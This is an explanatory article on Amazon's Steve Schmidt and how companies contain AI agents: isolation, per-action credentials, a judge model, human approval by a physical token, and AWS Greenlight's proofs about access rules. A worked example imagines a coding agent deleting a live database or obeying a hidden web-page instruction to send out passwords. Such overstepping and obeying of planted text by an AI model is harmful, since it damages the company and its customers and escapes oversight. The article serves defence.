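Schmidt told Runtime that defenders were benefiting far more from AI than attackers were. Attackers mostly used it for phishing and social engineering, as CJ Moses had warned in Anaheim, and less skilled ones used it to write malicious code. Amazon hadn't yet seen an attack in which someone only named a target and an AI system did the rest.

This was Schmidt's judgement. He sees a great many attacks, but he gave no figures comparing the two sides. Amazon can time its own engineers, but it can only guess how much of an attacker's work a model did. Schmidt was also careful not to promise that the lead would last. According to accounts of his 2026 HumanX talk, he made the weaker claim that AI gives defenders an opportunity to get ahead of attackers.

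Schmidt was firmer about decisions. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so he said in June 2025 that anyone who acts on an answer to block something has "got to be really sure it's correct". He said a skilled person had to confirm that blocking was the right action at that moment.

However, Schmidt also told Runtime that agents would soon carry out some repairs themselves, within limits people had set beforehand. This is a different kind of oversight, because a person who sets the limits may never see the individual action.

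### From data to agents

Schmidt's work already involved AI agents in 2025. In June, theCUBE (2025) reported that Amazon used them to test and strengthen its defences. In an undated episode of the podcast Future Ready Leadership, he discussed how agents would force companies to rethink the way they check identities, verify a model's output and keep parts of a system separate.

On 8 April 2026, Schmidt made agents his main subject in a 20-minute session at HumanX, an AI conference in San Francisco (HumanX, *How Amazon Is Keeping Humans in Control of AI Security*, 2026). On 13 May, the podcast Equity released a 21-minute conversation with him from the conference. The episode description, TechCrunch's *Amazon's Steve Schmidt on why your AI agents are your biggest security risk* (2026), suggests that AI tools inside a company may be a bigger liability than hackers trying to get in.

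Two written accounts describe the episode in detail: an unsigned summary with the same title (2026) and Recall's *Amazon's Steve Schmidt on AI agents gone rogue (Live at HumanX)* (2026). Both look machine-written, and the unsigned one spells Anthropic's Mythos model "Meethos", so they are unreliable for Schmidt's exact words. But both describe the same main measures, as does The Cryptonomist's *AI Security with Amazon* (2026), dated the day of the talk.

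Schmidt's three questions from 2023 were mostly about the data an employee sends to a model, but an agent can also act with the employee's access.

Suppose a programmer at the furniture maker installs a coding agent on her laptop and asks it to speed up the company's website. The agent runs under her account, so it can open her saved passwords and every customer record she has access to. It might delete the live database while trying to rebuild it. Or it might read a web page with a hidden instruction to send the passwords to a stranger.

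The company may not know that the agent is there. Security people call this "shadow AI", and Schmidt thought it was a natural result of employers pushing staff to use AI. He said security teams that saw blocking agents as their job were wrong. This fits his 2024 advice that security experts should be a gas pedal and not a gate.

### How to contain an agent

Schmidt's first recommendation was for companies to find out which agents their employees have installed, what data each one can reach, who can use it and where its output goes. According to Recall, he suggested using software that lists the programs on employees' machines. Such a list goes out of date whenever someone installs something new, so the company has to keep checking.

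The other measures work together. If the furniture maker adopted all of them, the programmer's request would go like this:

1. The agent runs in a container or a virtual machine, a closed-off environment on a computer, with the website's code but none of her passwords.
2. It has its own identity, separate from hers, and every request it makes also carries her identity.
3. To read the website's traffic records, it has to get a credential, a kind of digital key, from a service outside the container.
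4. A second model, which the summaries call a "judge", assesses whether the request is reasonable for this person and this task.
5. If it is, the service issues a credential for that one action and logs the programmer, the agent and the data.
6. If the action could do serious damage, such as deleting the live database, a person has to approve it by touching a physical security token.

Amazon already had a precedent for the last step. According to the unsigned summary, it had used an internal system called Midway for 12 to 14 years to require two people to approve sensitive changes to its working systems.

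The approval must happen outside the container. If the furniture maker just writes "ask before you delete anything" in the agent's instructions, the agent may not follow it, or a hidden instruction on a web page may override it. Schmidt also warned that attackers could tamper with the agent's instructions, so companies should protect them like other sensitive property and watch for unauthorised changes.

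Isolation is probably the most valuable of these measures, because it limits the damage even when the agent behaves badly. The judge is less dependable, since it is also a model and may accept a harmful request that looks sensible. Human approval works well if it is rare, but someone who gets 200 requests a day will soon stop reading them. The log lets the company find out afterwards that the programmer's agent read the customer table at 3.15 on Tuesday, which a regulator may well want to know, but it doesn't prevent anything by itself.

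Outside security researchers have found that agents can expose the AWS credentials they run with. That supports Schmidt's advice to tie each credential to a single action, because a thief could then do very little with a stolen one.

Schmidt also advised companies to label data as sensitive or not when they first store it, and said from experience that adding labels later is very hard. Without labels, the judge cannot easily distinguish a request for old product photos from a request for customers' home addresses.

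### The 87-second figure

Schmidt returned to the speed of attacks at re:Invent 2026. In an interview published on 3 December (Knight, 2026, *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up*), he said that an adversary had tripped one of Amazon's detection sensors in 87 seconds. "That used to be hours at least," he said.

The sensors belong to MadPot, Amazon's network of decoys, which look like ordinary servers and databases so that attackers will reveal their methods. The Record's *Amazon's Schmidt talks China, cyber traps and the battle in the cloud* reports that thousands of them are in place and that they helped expose Volt Typhoon, a hacking operation linked to China. Amazon studies the tools that attackers leave behind to help it protect customers' traffic. Knight also reports that MadPot caught attempts to use a flaw called PHP2Shell four days before the flaw was publicly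 disclosed.

The 87-second figure is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it seems. Schmidt had earlier told Runtime that attackers found a new sensor in about 90 seconds and tried to break in within three minutes. He said that most of these attempts were automated, but that attackers tended not to use AI for that kind of work. Most of the fall from hours to seconds therefore came before agents were in wide use, and ordinary scanning software can explain it.

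The two figures may not measure the same thing. Schmidt, as quoted, doesn't say when the 87 seconds began. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026), a second-hand account of the interview, counts them from when the adversary "began operating", while the 90 seconds ran from the launch of a sensor. The 87 seconds also appear to come from a single case.

Schmidt also claimed that AI lets state attackers, such as those of Russia and China, attack many more targets at once. "They're not necessarily getting better at what they do," he said. Accounts of his HumanX talk report the same view but give no figures for the increase in targets.

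Faster attacks leave less time for human approval, which comes too late if an intruder needs two minutes and the engineer on duty needs ten to read the evidence. According to Knight, by December 2026 Amazon's engineers were spending less time on individual analyses and more on directing automated systems, and people approved mitigations that could be intrusive. Eighteen months earlier, Schmidt had wanted a skilled person to confirm any action that blocked something.

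He may not have had the same systems in mind both times, but the later position seems to leave more to the software. For example, the software might now block one address that is clearly attacking a server on its own, but would still need a person before cutting off all traffic from a large internet provider. According to EconoTimes, Schmidt said that people who review an AI system's conclusion should ask whether it is correct and how they can prove it.

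### What AWS Greenlight can prove

Schmidt put the customer's question this way: "Can you prove with certainty that that data is or is not accessible?" AWS had a new product for such proofs, AWS Greenlight, which was in preview during re:Invent 2026. It applies automated reasoning to the rules for AI agents. Automated reasoning uses mathematical logic to work out what follows from a set of rules, so it can cover every possible case without testing each one.

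AWS had used the method on its own systems for about ten years. One of its older tools checks whether a storage folder is open to the internet. VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore* reported that AWS had announced agent controls based on the same method at re:Invent 2025, a year before Greenlight.

*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the new service denies an agent access to every tool and network destination unless the company allows it. A language model drafts the rules from material the company chooses, such as its procedures and records of what agents have done. Greenlight then checks the rules for conflicts and for routes to data the agent isn't approved to access, and people approve the result. The software that enforces the rules runs outside the agent, so the agent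 can't change them.

Suppose the furniture maker has an agent that orders timber, and these are the only rules about access:

- The ordering agent may read the orders folder.
- The ordering agent may use the reporting tool.
- The reporting tool may read the orders folder and the payroll folder.

The company wants to know whether the agent can reach the payroll folder. No rule gives it permission, but the agent can still reach the folder if it can use the tool and the tool can read the folder and send back what it finds. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, says that Greenlight looks for risky combinations of access like this one.

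The company changes the third rule so that the reporting tool may open the payroll folder only for requests from the personnel department. The agent has permission to use the orders folder and the tool, and neither now gives it a way into the payroll folder. This proves that the agent cannot reach the payroll folder, whatever instructions someone types or a supplier hides in an email. Testing 10,000 prompts without getting in would not prove this, because a different prompt might still work.

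The proof is about the folder, not salaries. If someone in personnel mistakenly copies a salary list into the orders folder, the agent can read it even though the proof is still correct. The proof also assumes that the rules describe the whole system and that the software enforcing them has no faults.

Logic can't show that the company chose the right rule either. Suppose its handbook requires a manager to approve purchases over £5,000, but the language model drafts a rule that applies the limit to each item instead of the whole order. An order for ten items at £4,000 each would go through without approval. The rule doesn't conflict with any other, so the checks might well find nothing wrong, and someone who knows what the handbook's rule was meant to do has to notice the mistake. Greenlight shows teams which past actions a proposed rule would have blocked, which helps them find rules that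 are too strict. It is less useful for finding rules that are too loose if no agent has yet made an order like this.

Delta Air Lines, whose security chief spoke in the Anaheim keynote, plans to use Greenlight to check that its AI agents follow the airline's policies. LoanLogics, which sells technology for auditing mortgages, wants to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders must follow. Both were still plans in December 2026, so they don't show how well the service works in practice.

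Even a correct rule leaves some decisions to the agent. The furniture maker might sensibly let the agent cancel any order under £5,000. If it cancelled a £300 order for glue the day before the factory ran out, Greenlight would not stop it.
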